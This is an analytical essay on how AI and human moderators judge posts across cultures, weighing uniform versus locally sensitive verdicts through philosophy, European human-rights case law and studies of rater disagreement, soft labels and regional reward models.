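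In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged such cases. Both wording and purpose influenced the verdicts of the people and every model. In case the models had memorised published examples, the researchers also wrote new ones after the models' training data ended, and the result held. People and all four models relied slightly less on the wording in the new examples. Further experiments brought the total to 13 models, and both wording and purpose still influenced their verdicts when the researchers changed the instructions or the answer scale.

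This makes it unlikely that models only match keywords, but it doesn't establish how much weight a company's moderator should give to purpose. Hannikainen and colleagues found that people in different countries vary in how strongly they favour the letter of a rule. A model with one fixed balance between letter and purpose will therefore match people in some countries better than in others.

Models' verdicts on the same case also varied less than people's. The average standard deviation was 1.16 among people but less than 0.6 for both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match human variation as closely as possible. This consistency helps a platform that wants uniform enforcement, but asking one model many times is a poor way to find out how much people would disagree.

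### Meta's AI moderators

These questions became more pressing in 2026, when Meta began shifting moderation from people to AI. The company says its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators, while staff have reported errors in languages other than English. Both can be true if the AI does better than people in English and worse in other languages. Suppose human moderators get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, so the AI gets 8.7% wrong overall. If 80% of decisions concern English posts and the AI gets 5% of those wrong, it must get 23.5% of the rest wrong, more than twice the human rate.

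The 13% figure also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta measured the AI the same way it audits its moderators, the figure shows only that the AI matches Meta's reading of the policy more often than the moderators do. Under the old rule on "shaheed", a system that removed every news report using the word for a listed person would have had a perfect score. An AI trained on auditors' verdicts would have a further advantage, because it would have learned to predict how auditors judge posts.

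AI and human moderators could affect users differently even if they make the same number of mistakes. A user who appeals to a second person may get a fresh reading, as happened with the Instagram post about reclaimed Arabic words. If the appeal goes to the same model, the model will probably repeat its first decision. A model that misinterprets a word in one dialect could also make the same wrong decision on every post that contains it.

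Meta could test its claim on random samples of posts in each language, including posts that stayed up. Trained speakers of the relevant dialect would apply the full policy to each post without knowing what the AI or the human moderators had decided. Meta would then report wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language, along with how often the speakers disagreed. If the speakers were evenly split on a post, neither the AI's decision nor the moderator's should count as a mistake.

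## Whether consistency or local sensitivity should decide the training target

Better measurements would not determine which verdict a company's models should learn. Suppose raters in two countries fully understand a post and the policy but still disagree about whether the post should stay up. The company could give everyone the same verdict, apply one principle whose verdict depends on local facts, or let each region follow its own norms. Philosophers and judges argued about these options long before social media existed.

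Three posts help to show where the options differ:

- The first contains a word that is a slur in Moroccan Arabic and harmless in other dialects.
- The second is a video of a traditional ceremony, such as the Zulu reed dance, at which women dance bare-breasted.
- The third defends same-sex relationships in a country where most people condemn them.

### The same verdict everywhere

The usual argument for uniform verdicts is fairness. If two people post the same thing and the company deletes only one post, it has treated like cases differently. Uniform verdicts are also easier to predict, because users can learn what a platform allows from what happens to other people's posts. Company representatives also told Elswah and colleagues that a single policy helps them resist government pressure. A company that has made an exception for one government will find it harder to refuse another.

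These are good reasons for consistency, but they don't determine which verdict a company should give everywhere. A platform that deleted every defence of same-sex relationships worldwide would be as consistent as one that deleted none. Consistency can also spread the restrictions of the strictest major market to people who had no say in them.

Treating like cases alike requires deciding which cases are alike. The slur is spelled the same in Rabat and Amman, but it insults people only in Rabat. A strictly uniform rule would either remove harmless posts in Jordan or leave insults up in Morocco. Meta avoids this by keeping separate slur lists for different markets. Supporters of uniform verdicts can accept such lists if they regard the two uses as different words.

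Traditional ceremonies are a harder case for those who favor consistency. A company could add an exception for them to its nudity rule and apply it everywhere. That would be fair to Zulu dancers, but viewers in more conservative countries would see videos that break their own norms. Without the exception, the rule would be unfair to the dancers. Either rule could be applied uniformly, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

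A single written policy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, where only 10% of its users lived. The figure doesn't cover slurs or nudity, but it shows that a company can publish one set of rules for everyone and still enforce them very unequally.

### One principle, different local facts

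A principle can apply to everyone without requiring the same thing of everyone. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, gives the example "Pay your debts", which doesn't specify how anyone should repay. O'Neill argues that an abstract principle can rule out some actions while leaving room for circumstances. This is a reply to critics who say universal principles are too abstract to guide people, or that they impose heartless uniformity on different situations. O'Neill adds that one principle cannot have both faults.

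The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in the book *What We Owe to Each Other*, calls a view of this kind parametric universalism. The principle stays the same everywhere, and local conditions work like the variables in a formula. The three options for moderation can be written as:

- Same verdict everywhere: verdict = f(post)
- One principle, local facts: verdict = f(post, local facts)
- Authority of local norms: verdict = f_region(post)

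In the last formula, each region supplies its own rule. A programmer could always rewrite a set of regional rules as a single rule with the region as an input, so the last two options may look identical in software, but they differ in what justifies a local verdict. Under parametric universalism, a local fact counts only if the principle explains why it matters. For example, a principle against degrading people explains why it matters that Moroccans use a word as a slur, but not why a post should come down merely because it appeared in Morocco.

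How moderators should treat the ceremony video depends on the purpose of the nudity rule. If the rule is meant to protect people in videos from sexual exploitation, the video should stay up everywhere, because the dancers are taking part in a public custom and that doesn't change with the viewer's location. If the rule is meant to spare viewers unwanted shock, the decision depends on the audience, and the platform could cover the video with a warning in some countries.

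For the post about same-sex relationships, the company has to decide whether disapproval is a relevant local fact. One way to approach this is Scanlon's test for moral principles, under which an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for free and informed agreement (Adams, 2001, *Scanlon's Contractualism*). A gay person could reasonably reject a principle that let the disapproval of others decide whether they may defend their own relationship. Without that principle, the majority would have to tolerate an opinion it dislikes, which seems a much smaller burden.

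A religious conservative might answer that it is just as reasonable to reject a principle that exposes children to such opinions. Adams argues that judgments about what people can reasonably reject already contain moral judgments, which threatens to make Scanlon's account of wrongness circular. Adams adds that circularity would matter much less if Scanlon offered only a criterion for telling right from wrong. A company needs only a criterion, so it could still use the test, but it couldn't present the result as morally neutral.

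Scanlon also gives custom a limited role. Adams discusses a passage where Scanlon argues for following established practice when several principles could acceptably govern an activity. How much people cover their bodies in public may be such a case, which would give TikTok's regional clothing rules some justification, though women who object to a local dress code might reasonably disagree. Adams thinks Scanlon regards these cases as fairly peripheral to morality, so using the same argument to silence gay people would be a stretch.

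The practical drawback of parametric universalism is that someone has to find out the facts. Scanlon accepts that even familiar moral principles are hard to apply without judgment, and a moderator with 19 seconds per post has little time to exercise it. Policy staff would have to turn the principle into word lists and exceptions in advance. Those lists would sometimes be wrong, and users would find it harder to predict what they may post.

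### Local norms with authority of their own

Some people go further and argue that a region's norms should determine the training target simply because they are local. They may appeal to moral relativism, self-government or objections to the dominance of Western companies, and these arguments support different verdicts.

Relativism comes in several forms. Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes three:

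- Normative relativism holds that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands.
- Moral judgment relativism holds that a statement such as "this is wrong" implicitly refers to a particular person, group or set of standards.
- Meta-ethical relativism concerns what makes moral judgments true or justified.

Normative relativism has the most direct consequences for conduct. Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* describes a version in which people should conform to the code of their own society.

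Relativism supports local moderation less than it appears to. Moderators and executives delete the posts, so a relativist has to ask which society's code applies to them. An executive who followed California's code would impose Californian norms on Morocco. The relativist could add that companies should respect the norms of every place where they operate, but that is a universal principle and needs its own justification.

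A stronger argument is that people should have a say in the rules they live under, and people in different countries want different rules. Northeastern University's *Free speech on social media doesn't mean the same thing* describes a survey that asked whether governments should temporarily block apps or websites that persistently fail to remove misinformation. In the United States, 42% agreed, compared with 59% in Britain, 61% in South Korea and 71% in Mexico. If an American company applies American preferences in all four countries, it overrides the majority in the other three democracies.

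However, the survey question was about government action against misinformation, and survey results don't have the force of law. Democracies also limit what majorities can do, so a Mexican majority may be entitled to stricter rules on misinformation but not to silence a minority it dislikes.

The third argument is that uniform rules are an exercise of Western power. For *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, Shahid and Vashistha (2023) interviewed 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its rules. They felt they had no say in those rules, and some compared the appeals process to colonial bureaucracy. Some suspected that Facebook's software allowed swearing in English but penalized it in Bengali. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, people began to misspell the group's name because they believed just mentioning it led to restrictions.

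Shahid and Vashistha conclude that platforms should stop applying a single ethics worldwide and develop policies with local groups. Their interviews are good evidence of how restricted users experience moderation, but they can't show whether Facebook was stricter in Bangladesh than elsewhere. The participants were mostly educated, affluent men from cities, and only one was a woman. Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026) nevertheless cites the interviews in an article about how moderation fails women in the Global South.

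Objecting to Western dominance is also different from wanting local majorities to decide. Shahid and Vashistha criticise platforms for suppressing minorities and political dissidents, so their argument gives a company reason to protect the post about same-sex relationships, even though local norms alone would count against it.

The likely verdicts are:

| Post | Same verdict everywhere | One principle, local facts | Authority of local norms |
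|---|---|---|---|
| Slur in one dialect | Remove everywhere or nowhere, unless the two uses count as different words | Remove where people use it as a slur | Remove where people consider it a slur |
| Bare-breasted ceremony | Keep everywhere or remove everywhere | Keep, perhaps with a warning for some audiences | Keep in South Africa, remove in some other countries |
| Defence of same-sex relationships | Keep everywhere or remove everywhere | Keep, unless disapproval is a relevant fact | Remove if the majority decides |

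The slur causes little dispute, because a word's meaning depends on how people use it. For the ceremony, the question is whether the dancers' norms or the viewers' norms should count. The dispute is deepest over same-sex relationships, where everyone may understand the post the same way and the only local difference is that more people disapprove.

### The margin of appreciation

For decades, European judges have had to apply one text, the European Convention on Human Rights, in countries with different moral views. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but allows a state to restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of several listed aims and is "necessary in a democratic society". One of those aims is the protection of morals, which the Convention does not define.

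*Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a European Court of Human Rights case, was about *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. Publishers had released versions in France, Italy, Greece and many other countries. In London, police seized more than 1,000 copies in 1971, and a court fined the British publisher, Richard Handyside, for possessing obscene books for gain. He lost an appeal in England and then complained that Britain had violated Article 10.

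The Court first found that the prosecution had a basis in English law and the legitimate aim of protecting young people's morals. It was harder to decide whether the prosecution was necessary. The judges saw no uniform European conception of morals, and thought national authorities were usually better placed to judge what morals required because of their contact with "the vital forces of their countries". The Convention therefore left each state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to make its own assessment.

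That range had limits, because the Court kept the final say and could review a state's aims, its reasons and even the decisions of its courts. The Court also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But the book was intended for children from the age of 12, and some passages could have encouraged them to do harmful or illegal things. The Court found, by 13 votes to one, that the English judges had stayed within their margin.

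Handyside had pointed out that most member states allowed the book. The Court answered that each state had responded to its own circumstances, and that the Convention permits restrictions but never requires them. Denmark could therefore allow the book without this proving that the English ban was unnecessary.

A platform could copy this arrangement by letting regional staff propose a stricter reading of a global policy, publish their reasons and defend them before an independent reviewer. Regional rules without published reasons or review would lack this check on local discretion.

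The only dissenting judge, Hermann Mosler, accepted the margin of appreciation but thought Britain had exceeded it. The police had stopped less than 10% of the print run, so the seizure could not have protected many children. Authorities in Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands had not acted against the book, and a Scottish court had acquitted a bookseller. Mosler found it difficult to understand why London needed a ban when those places did not.

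In *Fifty years after Handyside*, Foster criticises the Court's later reluctance to challenge national laws on blasphemy, indecency and obscenity, which left literature and art with less protection than other kinds of speech. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate global treaty, has said that states cannot rely on a margin of appreciation when they restrict expression.

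The *Schoolbook* shows how moral judgments of the time can affect information about a minority. The English appeal court praised the passage on homosexuality as compassionate and valuable, but worried that children might conclude that such relationships were permanent. Handyside had prepared a revised edition to avoid further prosecutions. It described homosexual tendencies as often temporary, and the authorities let it circulate.

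The Court has since become much less willing to defer to majorities on this subject. In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), it ruled for activists whom Russia had fined for banners with messages such as "Homosexuality is normal", and refused to make a minority's rights depend on acceptance by the majority. Under that ruling, a European state could not ban the third post merely because most of its people disapproved of it.

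### Who speaks for a region

A company that wants to follow local norms needs a source for them, and governments are often a bad one because some punish criticism of their own leaders. Hiring local people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shahid and Vashistha warn that platforms have recruited moderators from existing power hierarchies and government agencies, which can help authorities suppress dissent. Some of their Bangladeshi participants wanted the administrators of Facebook groups to help resolve violations, while others feared that this would only enforce the administrators' biases. One participant objected to treating India as a model for all of South Asia.

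Even a representative majority doesn't speak for everyone. *Styles of Moral Relativism*, an essay by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, discusses a story about medieval samurai who tested new swords on random passers-by. Fricker doubts that the passers-by or their families would have agreed with a relativist who might call the practice acceptable in its own time and place. A custom may exist only because powerful people can get away with it, and anyone who treats it as the morality of the whole society sides with them. Drawing on the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, Fricker argues that real moral cultures always include dissenters and are always open to criticism.

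Such a dissenter wrote the third post. Deleting it would not protect the region from outsiders, because the writer lives there too. Local people may also disagree about the slur and the ceremony. Some Moroccans may want to reclaim the word, and some South Africans may dislike seeing the dance online.

Defenders of local norms can reply that an American company is more powerful than most local majorities, so if relativism favours the strong, letting a policy team in California overrule everyone else does too. This is a good reason to give local people, including those who disagree with their neighbours, more influence over policy, but not to give the majority a veto.

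Treating raters as representatives is harder to justify than the deference to states in *Handyside*. A state usually has a legislature that can change its laws and courts that hear appeals. Raters have no public mandate, and users can neither vote them out nor ask them for reasons. When Indian raters call more chatbot answers unsafe than American raters do, the difference is evidence about those raters, not a decision made by India.

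### Whether human rights are neutral

Human rights are the most commonly proposed standard that belongs to no single company or region. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 19 protects expression and, like the European Convention, permits restrictions only when they are necessary for one of the aims it lists. TikTok describes international human rights as the baseline for its regional rules, and the Oversight Board uses them to review Meta's decisions.

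Critics object that a standard with Western roots cannot be used to judge Western power neutrally. Shahid and Vashistha trace platform policies largely to the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, requires states to prohibit incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, while the First Amendment protects much of what other democracies ban as hate speech. A company that replaced American free speech norms with international human rights law would therefore move away from American standards in some respects.

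The Literary Universals Project's *Contextual Universalisms* (2018) argues that ideas like freedom and dignity have more than one origin, and that the European Enlightenment produced only one version of them. It cites the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who holds that universal values appear only in the particular forms that cultures give them. This argument undermines the claim that human rights are purely Western, but it doesn't establish that people agree on how to apply these ideas. Two societies can both value dignity and disagree about whether a bare-breasted dance offends it.

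Many critics of universal standards rely on such a standard themselves. The encyclopedia article *Universalism* argues that feminist, critical race and postcolonial criticisms of universalism are valid but in a sense presuppose it. In moderation, for example, people who object that Meta spends too little outside the United States, or punishes swearing more harshly in Bengali, are asking the company to treat people equally, which is itself a universal standard.

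Still, human rights are not neutral between all moral views. They rule out silencing a minority merely because a majority disapproves, and some people sincerely believe that a society should be free to do that. No standard that stayed neutral on this question could decide the third post. Human rights are more useful as a burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove a post, who must name a legitimate aim and show that removal is necessary. This is usually easy for the slur, difficult for the ceremony and very difficult for the defence of same-sex relationships.

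### From different ratings to different policies

Differences between regional ratings cannot settle whether consistency or local sensitivity should decide the training target. In the D3CODE paper, Davani and colleagues warn that a group finding content more or less offensive "does not necessarily mean that content moderation policies should differ" for that group. They did not intend their results to define platform policies, and they do not consider any culture's labels more correct than another's.

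One of their most divisive comments shows why the warning matters. Its writer asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft changed God's law. Majorities in the Arab countries, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America and North America found the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. Only a few people per region rated it, but even a much larger sample would not show why people objected. A Canadian might have resented the comparison of same-sex marriage with theft, and an Egyptian might have objected to any mention of same-sex marriage. Both would have chosen "offensive", although they might want opposite policies.

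Before basing a policy on such ratings, a company would first need to know that people had understood the comment and were reacting to the same thing. Second, it would need a reason to remove content because it offends people, since many policies deliberately don't treat offense as sufficient. Third, it would have to consider how removal affects people in the region who disagree with the majority. Ratings can help with the first step, but the other two require moral argument.

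Philosophers have long warned against a similar inference, that because customs differ, each is right for the people who practise it. Fricker illustrates such differences with the ancient Greek historian Herodotus, who described Greeks and Indians as horrified by each other's treatment of the dead. Agreement wouldn't prove that a policy is right either. If majorities in all eight D3CODE regions had found a defence of same-sex relationships offensive, a company would still need a reason to delete it.

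Following regional ratings is riskiest when they concern minorities. Davani and colleagues found that regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. If a company let each regional majority decide these cases, those groups would often be outvoted on the rules that affect them most.

### When a verdict becomes a training label

All these arguments matter more when a company uses verdicts as training labels, because each verdict then helps decide many later posts rather than just one. If a classifier trained on 100,000 labels judges a billion posts, it makes 10,000 decisions for every label.

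Software also enforces local rules more thoroughly than people do. British police missed about 18,800 of the 20,000 copies of the *Schoolbook*, and most of those reached readers. Mosler saw this as a reason to doubt the ban, but the missed copies also limited the harm if the ban was a mistake. A classifier that had learned the English court's verdict would check every uploaded copy.

Labels can also outlast the norms behind them. The European Court noted that moral views vary over time as well as between places. According to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the uncensored book did not appear in Britain until 2014. If established practice justifies a local rule, as Scanlon argues, that justification ends when people abandon the practice. A company would then have to discard the old labels, as it would after changing a rule, so it needs to record the date and place of each label.

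The effects can also cross borders, whereas the English ban did not stop anyone from buying the *Schoolbook* in Copenhagen. If raters in one country mark defences of same-sex relationships as violations, pooling their verdicts with everyone else's raises the violation scores of such posts even in countries where most people support same-sex marriage. A chatbot trained on similar judgments might hedge when a student in Chile asks for arguments for same-sex marriage, a result that neither the Chilean public nor the public in the raters' country would have chosen.

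Keeping a separate training target for each region would reduce this spillover, but the model would then have to infer which region's norms apply, and language is an unreliable guide. A gay Moroccan in Paris may write in Moroccan Arabic to friends in France, relatives in Rabat or both. A model that inferred location from dialect would apply Moroccan norms to someone who may have left Morocco to escape them.

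Parametric universalism suggests a different target, in which the model learns how the verdict depends on the relevant facts. The label for the slur would need to include the dialect and how local people use the word, and the label for the ceremony would need to include the kind of event the video shows. If the training data contain only the region and the verdict, a model will learn a local prejudice the same way it learns the local meaning of a word.

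A reasonable default is therefore to train shared models towards one verdict, and to add a local difference only when someone can name the fact behind it and explain why that fact matters under the policy. This would be slower than collecting ratings and would leave staff with difficult moral judgments. Some regional majorities would also dislike the result, particularly when a post defends a minority.

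A company sometimes has to obey a local law that it would not choose to follow elsewhere. It can apply the law as a separate rule in that country and keep the resulting removals out of the shared training data. If the country repeals the law, the company can delete the rule without finding out what its models learned from it.

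## Ways to represent disagreement in labels and models

A company that trains its models towards one verdict can still record who disagreed with that verdict. Researchers have developed several ways to do this. They differ in what information they preserve and which decisions they leave to the company.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding speech, and the answer includes a joke about mothers-in-law. Three raters in each of three regions judge whether the answer breaks a rule against demeaning people because of their sex. All three raters in region A find a violation, none in region B do, and one in region C does.

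| Method | What the company stores | What the model predicts | What the company must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Allowed" | Allowed | Whom to hire as raters |
| Soft label | 44% "violates" | A score of about 0.44 | The score at which to block an answer |
| One output per rater | Nine verdicts and who gave them | Four violations, five not | How to combine nine predictions |
| Chosen panel | Nine verdicts and the raters' backgrounds | 7 of 12 votes to block if A has half the seats, about 5 if seats are equal | Who sits on the panel |
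| Region-specific reward models | Three separate sets of ratings | −1.4 in A, 1.4 in B, 0.4 in C | Which model serves which user |
| Distribution over rewards | The ratings, with or without regions | Scores from −1.4 to 1.4, averaging 0.14 | Whether to follow the average or the low end |
| Model that reads the policy | The policy, with ratings as test cases | Depends on the wording | What the policy should allow |

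The soft label records that four of nine raters objected, but not that three of the four came from region A. An answer with one objection in A, one in B and two in C would have the same label. A model with one output per rater avoids this loss because it learns to predict each rater's verdict separately.

A model that predicts each rater's verdict also lets a developer choose a panel of raters whose predicted verdicts count. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes this approach, which is called jury learning. If the panel has six seats for region A and three each for B and C, the expected vote to block the joke is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 of 12. With four seats per region, it is about 5.3. The developer can change the panel without collecting new ratings, so anyone checking the system needs to know who was on it.

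For the reward models, assume that raters who found a violation prefer a speech without the joke and that everyone else prefers the joke. If a share s of a region's raters prefer the joke, the region's reward model learns this difference between the scores of the two speeches:

score with joke − score without joke = ln(s / (1 − s))

Nobody in A prefers the joke, which would make the difference infinitely negative. To avoid this, the numbers in the table include one imaginary rater on each side, which makes the shares 1/5, 4/5 and 3/5.

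Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count result, also proposed reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A chatbot trained on the average of this distribution would tell the joke, because the average, 0.14, is above zero, but one trained to avoid very low scores would leave it out.

Markov and colleagues cited research in which models that predicted each rater's labels separately did at least as well as models trained on combined labels, and also gave a useful estimate of how much raters would disagree.

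### Three methods on the same Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga published the newest direct comparison in November 2026. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, mostly from discussions of marriage, work, dress and women's rights. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether every comment was sexist. The raters had to apply a definition with examples, so this was prescriptive rating. All three agreed on 66% of the comments, which the researchers call "unanimous". They call the other 34% "contested".

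Carelessness probably explains only a minority of the disagreements. Every rater judged at least 95% of the hidden test comments correctly, and raters repeated their own earlier judgments 93% of the time. But they differed in strictness, especially in Morocco, where one rater called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

The researchers trained two small Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, using either majority labels, soft labels or one output per rater. All three methods predicted the majority verdict about equally well. Their Macro-F1 scores (the mean of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments) were between 0.751 and 0.755 when averaged over both models and the three dialects.

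A second measure compared the predicted share of raters who would call a comment sexist, ŝ, with the actual share, s:

distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|

If one of three raters called a comment sexist and the model predicted that none would, the distance is 0.67. The table shows how this distance changed when the researchers trained on soft labels instead of majority labels, using comments in all three dialects. Negative numbers mean that the model's predictions moved closer to the raters' labels.

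| Model | Contested comments | Unanimous comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | −0.258 | +0.104 | −0.007 |
| AraBERT | −0.214 | +0.078 | −0.011 |

Soft labels improved predictions on contested comments and worsened them on unanimous ones. Because more than two-thirds of the test comments were unanimous, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and neither overall change was statistically significant. A model would produce this pattern if it simply became less confident about everything. For example, if it raised its prediction from 0.05 to 0.20 for every comment it considered harmless, it would get closer to the raters' judgments when one of the three raters objected and further away when none did.

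When the researchers trained a separate model for each dialect, outputs for individual raters reduced the average distance slightly more than soft labels did (0.470, compared with 0.486 for soft labels and 0.508 for majority labels). But this improvement was statistically clear only for Egyptian Arabic.

No method reliably identified the contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model was more uncertain about the contested one 67% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and a simple program that looked only at which words a comment contained got up to 60%. A company that sends posts to human reviewers only when its classifier is unsure would therefore miss many of the posts that people disagree about.

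Having only three raters per dialect makes disagreement harder to predict. If 20% of Moroccans would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen Moroccans would split over it with probability 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³, or 48%. Even a perfect model of Moroccan opinion could not predict whether a given trio would split. More raters per comment would make the distinction between contested and unanimous comments more meaningful, but would cost more.

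Bazaid and Zubiaga used different comments and different raters for each dialect, so their study can't show whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans judge sexism differently. They plan to have some comments judged by raters from the other two dialect groups.

### Religious advice on modesty

A model that is given the policy with each post doesn't need training on ratings, and the company can change the rules without retraining it. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this approach by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism and a few rated comments. It matched the majority verdicts slightly better than AraBERT did (Macro-F1 of 0.799 versus 0.771), but it made different mistakes.

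GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist. Of 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both Arabic models classified correctly, 35 gave women religious advice on how to dress or behave, and 22 neutrally discussed gender roles, money or law. All three raters had judged 23 of the 35 comments with religious advice not sexist. One of those 23, an Egyptian comment labeled by Egyptian raters, told a "sister" that the hijab was an obligation for Muslim women rather than a choice.

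The Arabic models more often missed sexism without an obvious insult, such as a Saudi comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children. Although the systems' overall scores were similar, one would remove religious discussion and the other would leave up demands for obedience.

GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged even more content when the researchers replaced the raters' definition with a gender-neutral one, but using the raters' definition did not solve the problem. The prompt also left out the borderline cases in the raters' guidelines. Adding them might help, since detailed guidelines help human raters. Bazaid and Zubiaga could not determine whether the model was biased against religious content or read gender norms differently from the raters.

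Replacing raters with such a model would also favour some raters' judgements over others'. In Morocco, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter raters on 83% to 85% of comments and with the most lenient on 73%.

Asking the model how many of the three raters would call a comment sexist worked better than asking whether the comment was sexist. Its Macro-F1 rose to 0.809, and its average distance from the raters fell from 0.467 to 0.398. Smaller models did poorly on this question. Fanar, an Arabic model, gave a number above three for 958 of 1,347 comments.

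### Discussion and the Tigray study

A dataset that keeps every rater's verdict also keeps their mistakes. Majority voting filters out most mistakes that raters make independently. If each of three raters misjudges a clear post 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But voting works badly when only one rater knows what a post means, because the other two can outvote that rater.

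A study of the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, shows how often this can happen. Abdelkadir and colleagues published it in 2025 as *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. Seven people, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, spent four months judging posts from Twitter, now called X. They applied rules based on the platform's own policies and met to discuss their disagreements. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* reports that they judged 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million, and that all seven were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English.

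The experts initially disagreed 71% of the time, and this fell to 40% after five meetings. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, quotes the paper's finding that 51% of majority-vote labels differed from the labels the group reached through discussion. If the 51% is a share of all posts, and discussion never changed a unanimous label, the group overruled the majority on about 72% of the posts the experts initially disagreed about.

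One disputed post said "Clean the cockroaches" in Amharic. To recognise it as a call for genocide, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. An expert who had lived in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the meaning, while one who lived abroad and had been archiving such posts recognised it at once. If only one of the seven experts had known, the majority label would have been "allowed" and the soft label 14% "violates", but discussion could have corrected the other six verdicts.

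Other disputes concerned the word "Woyane", which has several meanings. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Nuredin Ali, 2026) explains that the word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but that Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front. People also used it for Tigrayans in general. Moderators need to know which meaning applies, because a policy may protect an ethnic group but not a party.

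Labels given after discussion are not necessarily correct. Iyer notes that one expert sometimes persuaded the others, and a confident person can be persuasive without being right. The experts also gained four months of experience, which may explain some of the fall in disagreement. Still, the cockroach example is hard to explain by persuasion alone, because the archivist contributed a fact that the others could check.

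Discussion can also expose faults in the rules. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of Arabic, French and Swahili posts about online violence against women, researchers met with their raters after each of the first two batches and found that the guidelines didn't cover posts that insulted men with female slurs. They clarified that such posts were gendered but usually not violence against women, had the raters label the earlier posts again, and kept only the latest labels.

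Replacing those labels made the training data consistent. Keeping the earlier verdicts as well, marked with the version of the rules that raters had used, would be better for later research. A company could store each person's first verdict, the reason for any disagreement and the final verdict after discussion, but train its classifier only on the final verdict. This would keep evidence of disagreement without training the classifier on mistakes that raters had already corrected.

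Having seven experts hold five meetings about 340 posts is far too slow for routine moderation. Companies could reserve discussion for posts that will become test cases or that involve a conflict. They would also have to let moderators disagree safely. Fifteen commercial moderators interviewed for the Tigray study described majority votes that the larger ethnic or gender group always won, and superiors who ignored their objections.

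### Reward models for seven countries

When disagreement remains after such corrections, a developer could train a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PRISM data, in which people compared chatbot answers. The researchers trained models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out Britain and the United States because they regarded those countries' opinions as the majority view.

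Their method starts with a general reward model. It removes a country's comparisons if the general model already agrees with the person who made them. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight:

weight = e^((score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) / β)

The scores come from the general model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. With β = 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scored the preferred answer 0.5 points lower, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points. Oh et al. want the models to learn subtle cultural differences without learning extreme views or errors.

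Each model's score is how often it correctly predicted which answer people in the country preferred. The table shows average scores over the seven countries for two general models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3.

| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only disagreements, without weights | 46.9% | 39.1% |
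| All comparisons, with weights | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Only disagreements, with weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtered and weighted, after tuning the settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

For the OpenAssistant model, the full method did slightly better than ordinary training on all of a country's comparisons, while using about half the data. For Tülu 3, it did worse than using no country data, and even the best version improved on the general model by less than half a percentage point. The largest gain was in Mexico, where the OpenAssistant model's accuracy was 60.9% with ordinary training and 67.7% with the untuned version. Countries were included only if they had more than 20 respondents, and 15% of those respondents were used for testing, so a small country's result could depend on three or four people.

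In another test, the researchers compared the models' scores with national survey answers. Average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, though it fell slightly in Australia. The test covered only four countries, which the researchers chose partly because their method had already worked best there.

The joke about mothers-in-law shows a weakness of the method. Suppose the general model scores the speech with the joke 2 points higher than the speech without it. The filter then discards all three ratings from B and C's two ratings in favour of the joke. It keeps C's dissenting rating and the three from A, each with a weight of e⁻², or 0.14. The model for C would train only on the outvoted rater, and would reflect the majority's view only as far as its general starting point already did. This may be why training only on disagreements, without weights, made the models worse than chance.

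Region A has the opposite problem. Its raters all agree with one another, but their ratings get little weight because they differ sharply from the general model's scores. The low weight is sensible if the raters made a mistake but unfair if they share a considered objection, and the score gap doesn't show which is the case. Oh and colleagues recognise that strong disagreement can come from either source.

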